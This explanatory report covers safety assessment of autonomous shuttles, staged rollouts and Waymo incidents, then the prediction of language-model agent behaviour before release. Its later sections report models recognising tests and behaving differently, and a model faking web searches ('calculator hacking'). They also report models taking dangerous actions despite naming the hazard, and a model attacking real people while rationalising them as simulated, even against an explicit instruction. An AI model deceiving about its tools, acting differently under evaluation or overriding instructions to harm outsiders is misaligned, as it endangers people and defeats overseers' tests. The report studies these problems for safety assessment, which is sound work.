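Stopping is safe only in some places. If the shuttle brakes at 6 metres per second squared from 15 metres per second, a driver 12 metres behind who brakes at the same rate after a one-second reaction will hit it, because the car travels 15 metres during that second. If the shuttle has room to brake at 3 metres per second squared instead, the same driver, still braking at 6, stops in time. The backup must therefore account for the traffic behind as well as the obstacle ahead. It must also avoid stopping on a level crossing.

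Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so some of the backups Hobbs and colleagues describe fly them in safe circles. Others move spacecraft to safe orbits. Auto GCAS must not act in some situations, including landing, refuelling in the air and failure of a system it depends on. Without the last restriction, a faulty navigation system could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

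Two protective systems can require opposite actions. For example, one may command a descent to avoid another aircraft while the other commands a climb to avoid the ground. Engineers can give priority to the more urgent danger, which keeps each system simple, or combine the two systems into one. A combined system can find a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it takes longer to develop and costs more.

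### Many units falling back at once

A fallback that is safe for one shuttle may block a town when the whole fleet uses it. This happened on a smaller scale with Waymo's vehicles during the San Francisco power cut. Suppose a faulty weather service reports ice and all 100 shuttles stop. If checking and restarting each one takes an employee two minutes, ten employees need 20 minutes to restart the fleet, and the stopped shuttles may hold up an ambulance as well as their own passengers.

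The developer can reduce this risk by making each shuttle check the report against its own sensors and giving it a fallback that needs neither an employee nor the mobile network. Assigning different stopping places in advance keeps shuttles from competing for the same one. The operator can then restart them in groups, beginning with those that block a junction. If the town has too few safe stopping places for the whole fleet, the operator has to find more or run fewer shuttles.

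## Releasing the system in monitored stages

Filters and backup controllers protect against dangers that engineers have modelled. A danger missing from the simulator may first appear after deployment. By increasing exposure in stages, a monitored rollout limits how many people such a danger can affect.

### Recording the forecast

Before the first trip, the developer should write down what the simulator predicts for the first weeks of service and give the assessor a dated copy. Without that record, the developer can easily find reasons, once the results are in, why a surprising number was to be expected.

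The forecast has to cover frequent events, because rare ones barely test the simulator. For the hypothetical shuttle's first 100,000 km, the simulator predicts no injury collisions, and it would almost certainly predict the same if it understated their rate tenfold. Injuries and collisions are lagging indicators, which measure safety after the fact. Leading indicators, such as near misses, suggest how safe the system will turn out to be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, note that the main concern with leading indicators is how they relate to actual accidents.

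Ten shuttles that each drive 200 km a day cover 10,000 km in five days. The developer might record this forecast for them:

| Leading indicator | Forecast for 10,000 km | Pause and investigate at |
|---|---|---|
| Braking harder than 4 m/s² | 40 | 60 or more, or 20 or fewer |
| Pedestrian within 1 metre of the moving shuttle | 6 | 14 or more |
| Growing swings within the lane | 0 | 1 |

If the forecast is right and the events are independent, chance alone would cause a pause under either of the first two rules less than once in 200 such periods. The rules set a lower limit on hard braking because a shuttle that rarely brakes hard may be failing to detect pedestrians. Engineers who check the counts every day should use a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often they look.

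### Choosing the first exposure

The second column below gives the bounds from the rule of three. The remaining columns show how likely the shuttle is to reach each total distance without an injury collision, for three possible true rates of such collisions per million km. The lowest rate, 0.42, is Waymo's.

| Total without an injury collision | 95% upper bound per million km | True rate 0.42 | True rate 2 | True rate 10 |
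|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million km | 30 | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 1 million km | 3 | 66% | 14% | Under 0.01% |
| 3 million km | 1 | 28% | 0.2% | Practically zero |

If the true rate is 10 injury collisions per million km, the operator should expect one in the first 100,000 km. Cutting the first stage to 10,000 km reduces the expected number to 0.1, but a clean record would then give an upper bound no lower than 300 per million km. Safety drivers who prevent nine in ten of these collisions achieve the same reduction over the full 100,000 km, so the developer gets ten times as much data on braking and near misses.

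A clean record with safety drivers does not show that the shuttle would have been safe without them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* explains that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. For every takeover, analysts therefore have to simulate what would have happened without it, using data recorded before the intervention. The paper also finds that coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors use them cautiously. One such record is a log of a monitor's errors that does not separate missed dangers from false alarms.

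The developer can begin more cautiously by running the software in a human-driven shuttle and recording its commands without carrying them out. This adds almost no risk for the public, but it has the same weakness as a replay, since the commands don't affect what happens.

### Rules for expansion, pause and withdrawal

The operator should set the rules for pausing or ending the service before release, when no passengers depend on it yet. Ending the service after one injury collision would be too strict, since a shuttle as safe as Waymo's cars would have a 72% chance of at least one such collision in 3 million km. One injury collision should instead lead to a pause and an investigation.

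Suppose the operator withdraws the shuttles after four injury collisions in the first million km. Shuttles that exactly meet the target rate would have about a 2% chance of reaching four, and shuttles with twice that rate would have only a 14% chance. The rule therefore catches only very bad systems, so leading indicators have to trigger most pauses.

A pause can cover one route, one kind of weather or one software version. The person who orders it should not be responsible for the service's growth, and the shuttles need a safe way to stop when ordered to.

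The rule for restarting matters as much as the rule for stopping. Suppose the old software entered one closed roadworks site in 50. If the new version passes 150 sites without entering one, the 95% upper bound on its entry rate is 3/150, or 2%, which is no better than the old rate. Showing a tenfold improvement takes 1,500 sites without an entry. Engineers can stage many of these on a track. They should first check that the simulator reproduces the original failure, because otherwise a simulated pass is weak evidence that the repair works.

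### Comparing the forecast with the street

Suppose the shuttles brake hard 70 times in the first 10,000 km instead of the forecast 40. The operator pauses, and the recordings show that most of the extra braking happened when pedestrians stepped off the kerb and then back. Simulated pedestrians never do this. The developer adds hesitating pedestrians to the simulation, reruns it over the same distance and records a new forecast for the next stage.

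The developer used the old count to correct the model, so only the next stage can test the new version. The ratio of 70 to 40 also does not support the safety case's assumption that the real collision rate is at most 16 times the simulated bound, because the gap between real and simulated rates may be very different for hard braking and for collisions.

The developer then revises the safety case, including any claims that the new evidence has weakened. Bishop and colleagues cite UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, under which developers update the case using feedback from operation. Monitoring under UN Regulation No. 185 would provide some of that feedback.

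### How large the next stage may be

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian inference uses what engineers knew before release. It ordinarily requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which few people could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of that distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an engineer who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method then finds the most pessimistic result among all distributions that fit this statement.

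Bishop and colleagues use it to decide how far a fleet may grow. Let p be the prior probability that the system has no design fault that causes accidents. Let k be the length of the next stage divided by all operation so far, which passed without an accident. In simplified form, the probability that the next stage also passes without one is at least the smallest value of

(p + (1 − p)xᵏ⁺¹) / (p + (1 − p)x), for x between 0 and 1.

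Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have completed the past operation without an accident. With p = 0.9 and k = 5, the worst case is x = 0.7, and the formula gives 94%. In that case the fault would quite likely have gone unnoticed so far, but the faulty system has only a 12% chance of covering six times the distance without an accident.

Suppose the shuttle's developer is 80% confident that the true collision rate is low enough to ignore over the next few million km.

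| Stage | k | Probability of no injury collision, at least |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.1 million km | No record yet | 80% |
| From 0.1 to 1 million km | 9 | 85% |
| From 1 to 3 million km | 2 | 92% |

The second stage is riskier than the third because it is longer relative to the record before it. If the operator wants at least 90% for every expansion, k can be no more than 3, so the totals after the first stage would be 0.4, 1.6 and 6.4 million km. The first stage has no earlier record, which is another reason to use safety drivers.

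An accident-free record covers less time when the fleet grows. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles operate for two years without an accident, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With k = 5, that record supports another 600 vehicle-months. The same five vehicles would take ten years to reach that limit, but if ten vehicles join every month, the fleet reaches it in about 10 months. If three vehicles join each month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period covered never falls below 15.4 months.

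Aviation has long relied on similar reasoning. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that Airbus A320s had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. Nobody could show before certification that an aircraft type would be safe for its whole life. The tests only had to justify confidence in the first six months of flying with a few aircraft, and the experience from those months justified confidence in the next six.

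### Where the calculation stops working

Under this version of the method, a single accident destroys all confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, but inadequate for a large fleet, which will have some accidents even if it is acceptably safe. They also doubt that anyone could claim a usefully high probability that complex learned software has no faults. A developer can instead claim a very low failure rate, as in the shuttle example, but that claim supports operation over only a limited distance.

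The result depends heavily on p, which comes partly from the simulator. Bishop and colleagues report that the 275 million death-free miles required in Kalra and Paddock's calculation fall to 69 million for someone who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. Few developers could justify that confidence before release. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that prior safety assessments can be badly wrong.

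Even a small chance that a system is unsafe can account for most of its risk. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of new airliner models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, while 10% have one on 1 flight in 100. A passenger on a newly certified model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it because the model might be one of the unsafe 10%. The probability that it is one of them falls quickly as the model completes flights without an accident.

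The method also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, so a summer without accidents does not justify the same confidence about winter. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how to carry evidence over when the new conditions are no worse for safety, as when a service moves from autumn and winter into spring and summer. The shuttle's developer would need data on weather, light and traffic to show that the new conditions are no worse, since more children may play outside in summer.

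### Testing an update on the old controller's data

Software updates are the most common reason the assumption of an unchanged system fails. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for testing an update before it controls anything. The developer trains the update in simulation, then evaluates it on recordings of the safe controller already in use.

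Dejavu applies importance sampling to the recorded actions, giving more weight to actions the updated controller would choose more often. Suppose the current controller yields at a crossing half the time, and the update would yield 80% of the time. Recordings in which the shuttle yielded then count 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and those in which it drove on count 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. If driving on causes a near miss in 10% of cases and yielding never does, the current controller has a near miss 5% of the time. The reweighted recordings correctly predict 2% for the update.

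On a longer trip, Dejavu multiplies the weights of successive actions. It then uses the same kind of bets as a confidence sequence to calculate an upper confidence bound on the update's average harm, which can be measured in any way. The update goes into service only if the bound is below a fixed limit.

This calculation does not use the simulator, so a poor simulator does not weaken the guarantee. It does produce updates that perform worse in reality, which need more data to pass or never pass. The guarantee covers the whole life of the system. Dejavu divides the permitted error probability into shrinking portions (a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, which add up to 1), so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe update stays limited however many updates follow.

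It depends on these assumptions:

- The cost at each step has a known maximum.
- The product of the weights stays below a known limit.
- The developer does not train or choose the update with production data or test results from the current controller.
- The first controller is safe, or its own data have shown this with a stated confidence.
- The recordings are independent of one another, and the real environment does not change.

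The limit on the weights is a serious restriction for vehicles because it forces the update to stay close to the current controller. If the update is 10% more likely than the current controller to take each recorded action, and the shuttle acts ten times a second, the weight reaches 2.6 after one second and almost 14,000 after ten. If the current controller always takes the same action in a given situation, its records provide no evidence about other actions in that situation.

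Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot avoiding hazards on its way to a goal, and a walk across a frozen lake. They compared it with three other methods over 20 training runs each. Dejavu met its safety guarantee in all three tasks and improved performance more than the other two safe methods. The third method, which learned directly in the production environment, performed best but often broke the safety limit.

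In these experiments, the "production environment" was a second simulation, and the training simulator was a deliberately inaccurate model of it. The experiments therefore tested the statistics but not the assumptions about a real street. "Safe" here means that the average cost is below the limit. For the shuttle's target of 1 injury collision in 100,000 trips, the paper's lower bound implies at least about 600,000 recorded trips at 95% confidence, even if the update never injures anyone. Dejavu is more practical for frequent events such as near misses. Tangri and Calliess name the amount of data it needs as the main limitation.

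### Waymo's expansion

Waymo releases its service city by city. In a new city, it first drives with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one but only for employees, and finally for the public (Báo Hà Tĩnh, *Waymo mở rộng xe tự lái hoàn toàn tại bốn thành phố*). *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that these three cities brought the total to 14 and the fleet to more than 4,000 vehicles, and that Waymo would invite riders there gradually. The steps are no longer small, as Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five cities within a week in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

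Waymo opened freeway rides to the public as a separate stage in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director named construction and police activity among the things that can be different on freeways, and both later caused trouble.

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway driving in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. The American road-safety regulator believed that all of them had the defect. Waymo returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

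On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that Waymo can return to freeways in California only when it has shown that its corrections work. At the end of the month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

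The stages limited the harm. Waymo says that the November incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, and the DMV could restrict freeways without stopping the service on ordinary streets. But the July decision to return came too early. The DMV found that earlier corrections had not fixed the problem (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

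### What the crash comparisons add

Waymo's average crash record did not show the trouble at construction zones. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and separates 11 types of crash. Overall, it found 79% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). A summary by Human Progress puts the reduction at 96% for crashes at intersections and 92% for those with pedestrians.

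In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. This figure is based on 64 crashes (Carrier Management, 2026), so chance variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The researchers also had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported.

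The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, excluding Austin, where the sample was small. An operator therefore cannot assume that its record in one city will be repeated in another. A staged release also needs continuous monitoring, and the IIHS warns that the national data are not good enough for this during a large-scale expansion.

### Cruise in October 2023

California uses permits to control each stage of releasing self-driving vehicles. A company needs one permit to test with a driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer a driverless service to the public. According to a paper for the California State Assembly, 36 companies have the first kind and six have the second.

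Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost the last two of these permits. In October 2023, one of its robotaxis in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Later that month the DMV suspended both permits but still let Cruise test with safety drivers, according to the statement in Automotive Fleet. *California Suspends GM's Cruise Robotaxis Citing Safety Risks* (Dnistran, 2023) reports that the DMV said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

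The accusation matters for any staged release, because a regulator deciding on the next stage depends largely on the operator's account of the last one. For the shuttle, the town could require that recordings of every collision go straight to the assessor, before the operator edits or summarises them.

### Is a staged release necessary?

The argument for releasing the system in stages is that testing the assumed factor of 16 before release would take as much driving as demonstrating safety directly. An operator who released the whole fleet at once would expose the whole town to the risk that this untested assumption is wrong.

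One objection is that a staged release still experiments on the public, including pedestrians who, unlike passengers, did not choose to take part. Shortly before Waymo announced its freeway service, California state senator Dave Cortese said the company's rapid growth was "risking the ultimate tragedy".

Delaying release can also injure people. If the shuttle were as much safer than human drivers as Waymo's cars appear to be, every million km driven by humans instead of the shuttle would lead to about two more injury crashes. But nobody knows before release that the shuttle is that safe, so this argument supports expansion after good results rather than the first stage. The justification for the first stage is that the expected harm is small even on pessimistic assumptions and that a public authority has accepted it.

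Small stages can also miss the most serious failures. A failure that injures someone once per million km has less than a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100,000 km, which ten shuttles would cover in 50 days. If the town has a power cut every two years, a 50-day stage has about a 7% chance of including one, and even then ten shuttles would be too few to cause a backlog of requests for help.

The operator can partly answer this objection by treating the increase in fleet size as a separate stage. Before moving from ten shuttles to 100, it could send all 100 out empty at night and make each one request help as often as it would in a power cut. New software can go to five shuttles first, so that a defect does not reach every vehicle on the same day. Both measures will still miss very rare events. A staged release is therefore necessary to support the claim about the shuttle's real collision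 rate, but not sufficient.

### Systems that get one attempt

If staged release were always necessary, landing a spacecraft on Mars could never be justified. The spacecraft has to land in a single attempt, through air far thinner than Earth's, and radio signals take minutes to arrive, so nobody on Earth can step in.

Engineers instead test the parts in conditions as close to the real ones as they can arrange. They can open the parachute high in Earth's atmosphere, where the air is also thin, fire the engines on a test stand and fly the radar over desert. Only simulation combines the parts into a complete landing, so engineers need large margins and models built by separate teams. Backups also help, but only if they fail for different reasons. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100 attempts will both fail once in 10,000. A shared fault that disables both once in 1,000 attempts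 raises that risk to about 1 in 900.

Such precautions do not always work. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. They give a 100% probability that the first version of Ariane 5's control system would destroy the rocket. Part of that software had a good record on Ariane 4, but Ariane 4 followed a different flight path, so that record was no evidence that the software would work on Ariane 5.

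The Mars example is also weaker evidence than it seems. A space agency can send several uncrewed landers before it sends people, so each mission is a stage in a longer release. When an uncrewed lander crashes, the agency loses its own equipment, so it can accept a risk that would be indefensible on a public street.

Few systems on Earth have to be deployed fully on the first attempt. A power-grid controller, for example, could first advise human operators, then control one region within narrow limits, before it takes over the whole grid. If the developer says the controller has to take over the whole grid at once, the assessor should ask which intermediate steps the developer considered and why each was impossible.

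## Predicting how language-model agents behave after release

Suppose the invented shuttle service uses a language model (an AI system that generates text) to answer passengers and change their bookings. This makes the model an agent, because it acts through a tool, the booking system. As with the shuttle's steering, each action affects what the system observes next, but here the effect depends mostly on how people and other software respond. A passenger who gets a refund by complaining may complain again next week and tell her friends to do the same. Engineers have no formula for predicting such responses, so they have to rely on recorded conversations or have another model play the passenger.

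A language model may notice signs of a test, such as a suspiciously convenient tool, and act differently because of them. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". For a simulation to be valid, the model has to behave in it as it would if it took the situation for real. A driving simulator doesn't have to meet this condition, because brakes work the same way whether or not they are being tested.

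### From recorded conversations to a forecast

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tries to deal with both difficulties by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they call deployment simulation. For the shuttle's booking assistant, it would have five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of passengers' messages to the current assistant, each with the conversation that led up to it, and delete everything that came afterwards.
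2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze the grading instructions and let another model count each kind. If 30 of 100,000 replies confirm a booking that the assistant never made, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.
5. After release, grade real replies with the same instructions and compare the rates.

This simulation goes further than a replay because the new model writes its own reply, but it is not a closed loop because nobody responds to that reply. If the new assistant is rude, the simulation counts the rudeness but not any argument that follows. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That is reassuring for chat, but less so for agents whose errors can build up over hundreds of steps.

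The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last release, GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tools. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business customers and chats with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover only part of what GPT-5.4 did after release.

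### Direction and size of the changes

A developer about to release a model first wants to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from deployment simulation with those from a test OpenAI already used, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

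Three of the prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, which the prompts never elicited from any model, so they could not predict a change. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the prompts. But the ties are still a fair criticism of the prompts, because a test that no model fails cannot show which model is worse. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecast, and the others are retrospective.

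The forecasts also give numerical rates, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 30 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 20 or 45. This accuracy seems less useful when compared with that of the simplest forecast, which assumes that every rate will stay as it was under the previous model.

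For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did no better than that overall. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not better (p = 0.66, where a small value would have been evidence of an improvement). It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this to many rates hardly changing and to their simulator's own bias, which affected its predictions most where there was little change to predict. The explanation is plausible, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

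The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the release, and the real rate would then have been more than three times the limit.

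The timing of the forecasts also matters for a safety case, because only forecasts made before a release can inform the decision to release. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulator and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team therefore could not have tuned the new forecasts to the results, but GPT-5.4 had already been released. The first forecasts, which did come before the release, were no better than assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.64). The team later found two mistakes in its inputs and reported the corrected figures. Each correction made deployment simulation look worse by comparison.

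### Simulated environment or conversation mix?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulator treats the model differently from the real service, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separate these causes by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. The total error is then a product:

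real rate / forecast = (real rate / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / forecast).

The first factor measures the error from the simulated environment, because the model and the mix of conversations are the same on both sides. The second measures the error from the change in the mix. Suppose the forecast for false booking confirmations is 10 per 100,000, the simulated rate on new conversations is 8 and the real rate is 24. The environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 3 and the change in the mix makes it too high by a factor of 1.25, so the real rate is 2.4 times the forecast.

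In the GPT-5.4 study, the environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the environment errors arose mainly because they ran the model through different software from the live service, a difference they have since corrected. This is encouraging for the method, since a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next year.

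The full split is possible only after release, but a developer can check the environment earlier by simulating the model already in service on its own conversations. If the simulated assistant confirms 8 false bookings per 100,000 and the real one confirms 24, something is wrong with the simulator. The check would miss an error that affects only the new model, such as one in a tool the old model rarely used.

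The effect of the conversation mix may not stay small. All four models were versions of the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the result would hold after a large change in what a model can do. If the shuttle's assistant became able to issue refunds, passengers would ask for them, but the old conversations would contain few such requests.

Outside auditors have no access to private conversations, so the researchers substituted 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. This increased the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the WildChat-based predictions correctly identified which of two models would do better in about 64% of comparisons. An auditor could use WildChat to notice a large problem, but not to confirm a developer's figure.

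### What the detection threshold leaves unseen

Williams and colleagues also searched a sample of about 700,000 items from GPT-5.4's real traffic for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list, and found none. To calculate how common a new kind could be without their noticing, they assumed that the search finds anything that occurs at least ten times. A behaviour expected 20 times in the sample has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new kinds, the chance of missing any that are this common is therefore at most 5%. This puts the threshold at 20 in 700,000, or about 1 reply in 35,000.

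In a service that produces 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur almost 3,000 times a day. One that occurs once in 10 million replies would happen ten times a day but have only a 7% chance of appearing in the sample. The threshold is also the same however severe the behaviour is. For the shuttle service, a false booking confirmation in 1 reply in 35,000 might be tolerable, but sending a passenger's home address to a stranger that often would not.

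The assumption about the search is weakly supported. When the researchers applied the search to a simulation of the earlier model GPT-5.1, they found that it would have detected calculator hacking before release, but this was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

Rare behaviour is just as hard to measure before release. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For future versions, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, as in importance sampling. Oversampling would not find a failure that only a new tool makes possible, because no past conversation would trigger it.

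### When the model uses tools

A recorded conversation contains only the results of the old model's tool calls. If the new model sends a different query to a travel booking system, the recording doesn't contain the result. Connecting the new model to the live system would provide it, but the model could then cancel real passengers' trips during the simulation.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate a coding agent's tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to some services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the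 time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the imitator, so a different judge might detect things that it missed. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own sessions produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, which is better evidence for the method. OpenAI now uses the method routinely, and its GPT-5.6 safety report lists forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal traffic.

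### Making a test hard to recognise

Starting from real conversations also makes the simulation harder for the model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from ordinary evaluations and 5.4% of those from real traffic. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated traffic. But most conversations in the sample are harmless, and a developer who wants to know whether an agent would sabotage its employer can't wait for a recorded conversation that offers the opportunity.

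The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to build such opportunities into realistic work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research when given the role of research assistant in an AI company. They used Petri, an open-source program in which one model simulates the user and the tools for the model being tested, and added the instructions and tools of a real coding agent.

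On ordinary coding tasks, the models could hardly tell the simulated sessions from the Institute's own. The best model picked out the simulated one 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. On the sabotage tasks, the models still recognised that they were being tested. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible tool result, from suspicion caused by the task. A better simulator can remove only the first kind. They argue that suspicion caused by the task does less harm to the test if the model will meet the same tasks in deployment, because it would be just as suspicious there. This argument gives little support to tests that use tasks the model will rarely or never meet in deployment.

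Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. But an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36%. The researchers also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. Their result is therefore some evidence that the models don't readily sabotage research, but it can't rule out sabotage in those circumstances.

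Five months later, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap by using more computation, in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. Before each step of a test, their simulator writes several versions of what the tested model will see next. A copy of that model criticises them and picks the one that looks most like real use. The researchers then asked the model to compare the finished test with a real conversation. The table shows how often it judged the test more realistic, where a perfect imitation would score 50%.

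| Model under test | Ordinary Petri test | With criticism and selection |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Even after the improvement, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recognised more than nine in ten tests as tests. Each model judged tests that a copy of itself had helped to design, so a different judge might recognise more of them.

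Realism also changed the results. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 took fewer unrequested drastic steps. The realistic tests rarely contained the blunt provocations that had triggered those steps, and they tended to drift from the situation the researchers wanted to test. A developer who wants to know how an agent reacts to an extreme order may have to accept a scenario that the agent can recognise as a test.

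### SayDo and the step from chat to action

A model's answers in conversation may be a poor guide to what it does with tools. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on 11 household and laboratory tasks in which a harmless instruction has a dangerous consequence. In one, someone asks the robot to move a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Each task came in six settings with the same information, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to closed-loop control of a simulated robot arm.

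The share of dangerous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. In the knife task, the models chose the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes when they gave a single answer and in 69 of 120 when they worked step by step. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accounted for the overall increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, while the three closed models showed no measurable rise. In 73% of all dangerous episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting, so ignorance was usually not the cause.

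The three open-weight models acted dangerously less often when their written reasoning showed that they suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rates were 24% with suspicion and 39% without. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in a share s of the test episodes, the measured rate would be

24% × s + 39% × (1 − s).

If the model were suspicious in one episode in ten, the test would give 37.5%, close to the 39% expected from a model that suspects nothing. The result would fall to 25.5% if the model were suspicious in nine episodes out of ten, understating the danger by about a third.

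Part of the difference may come from the setting rather than from suspicion. Suspicion appeared in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones, and dangerous actions were rarer in the single-answer settings anyway. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash concluded that the test probably called for the dangerous action, and carried it out. All the experiments were run in simulation, and Alt notes that they still have to be repeated on a physical robot.

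### A model that took real people for simulated ones

Mistaking reality for a simulation can be more dangerous than the reverse. In July 2026, during one of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In its reasoning, it treated them as simulated parts of the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in a simulator without internet access. Mythos 5 resumed its task from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the target was a real outsider. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real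 person. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

As in SayDo, correct answers did not lead to safe actions. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the target was simulated, such as that a person who used AI coding tools must be an AI agent. All the invalid reasons supported continuing with the task. The researchers describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, but say they have only indirect evidence of how training might have caused it.

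To find out whether the behaviour was isolated, they tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. The table shows how often each model attempted the last stage of an attack on an outsider, and how often its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated.

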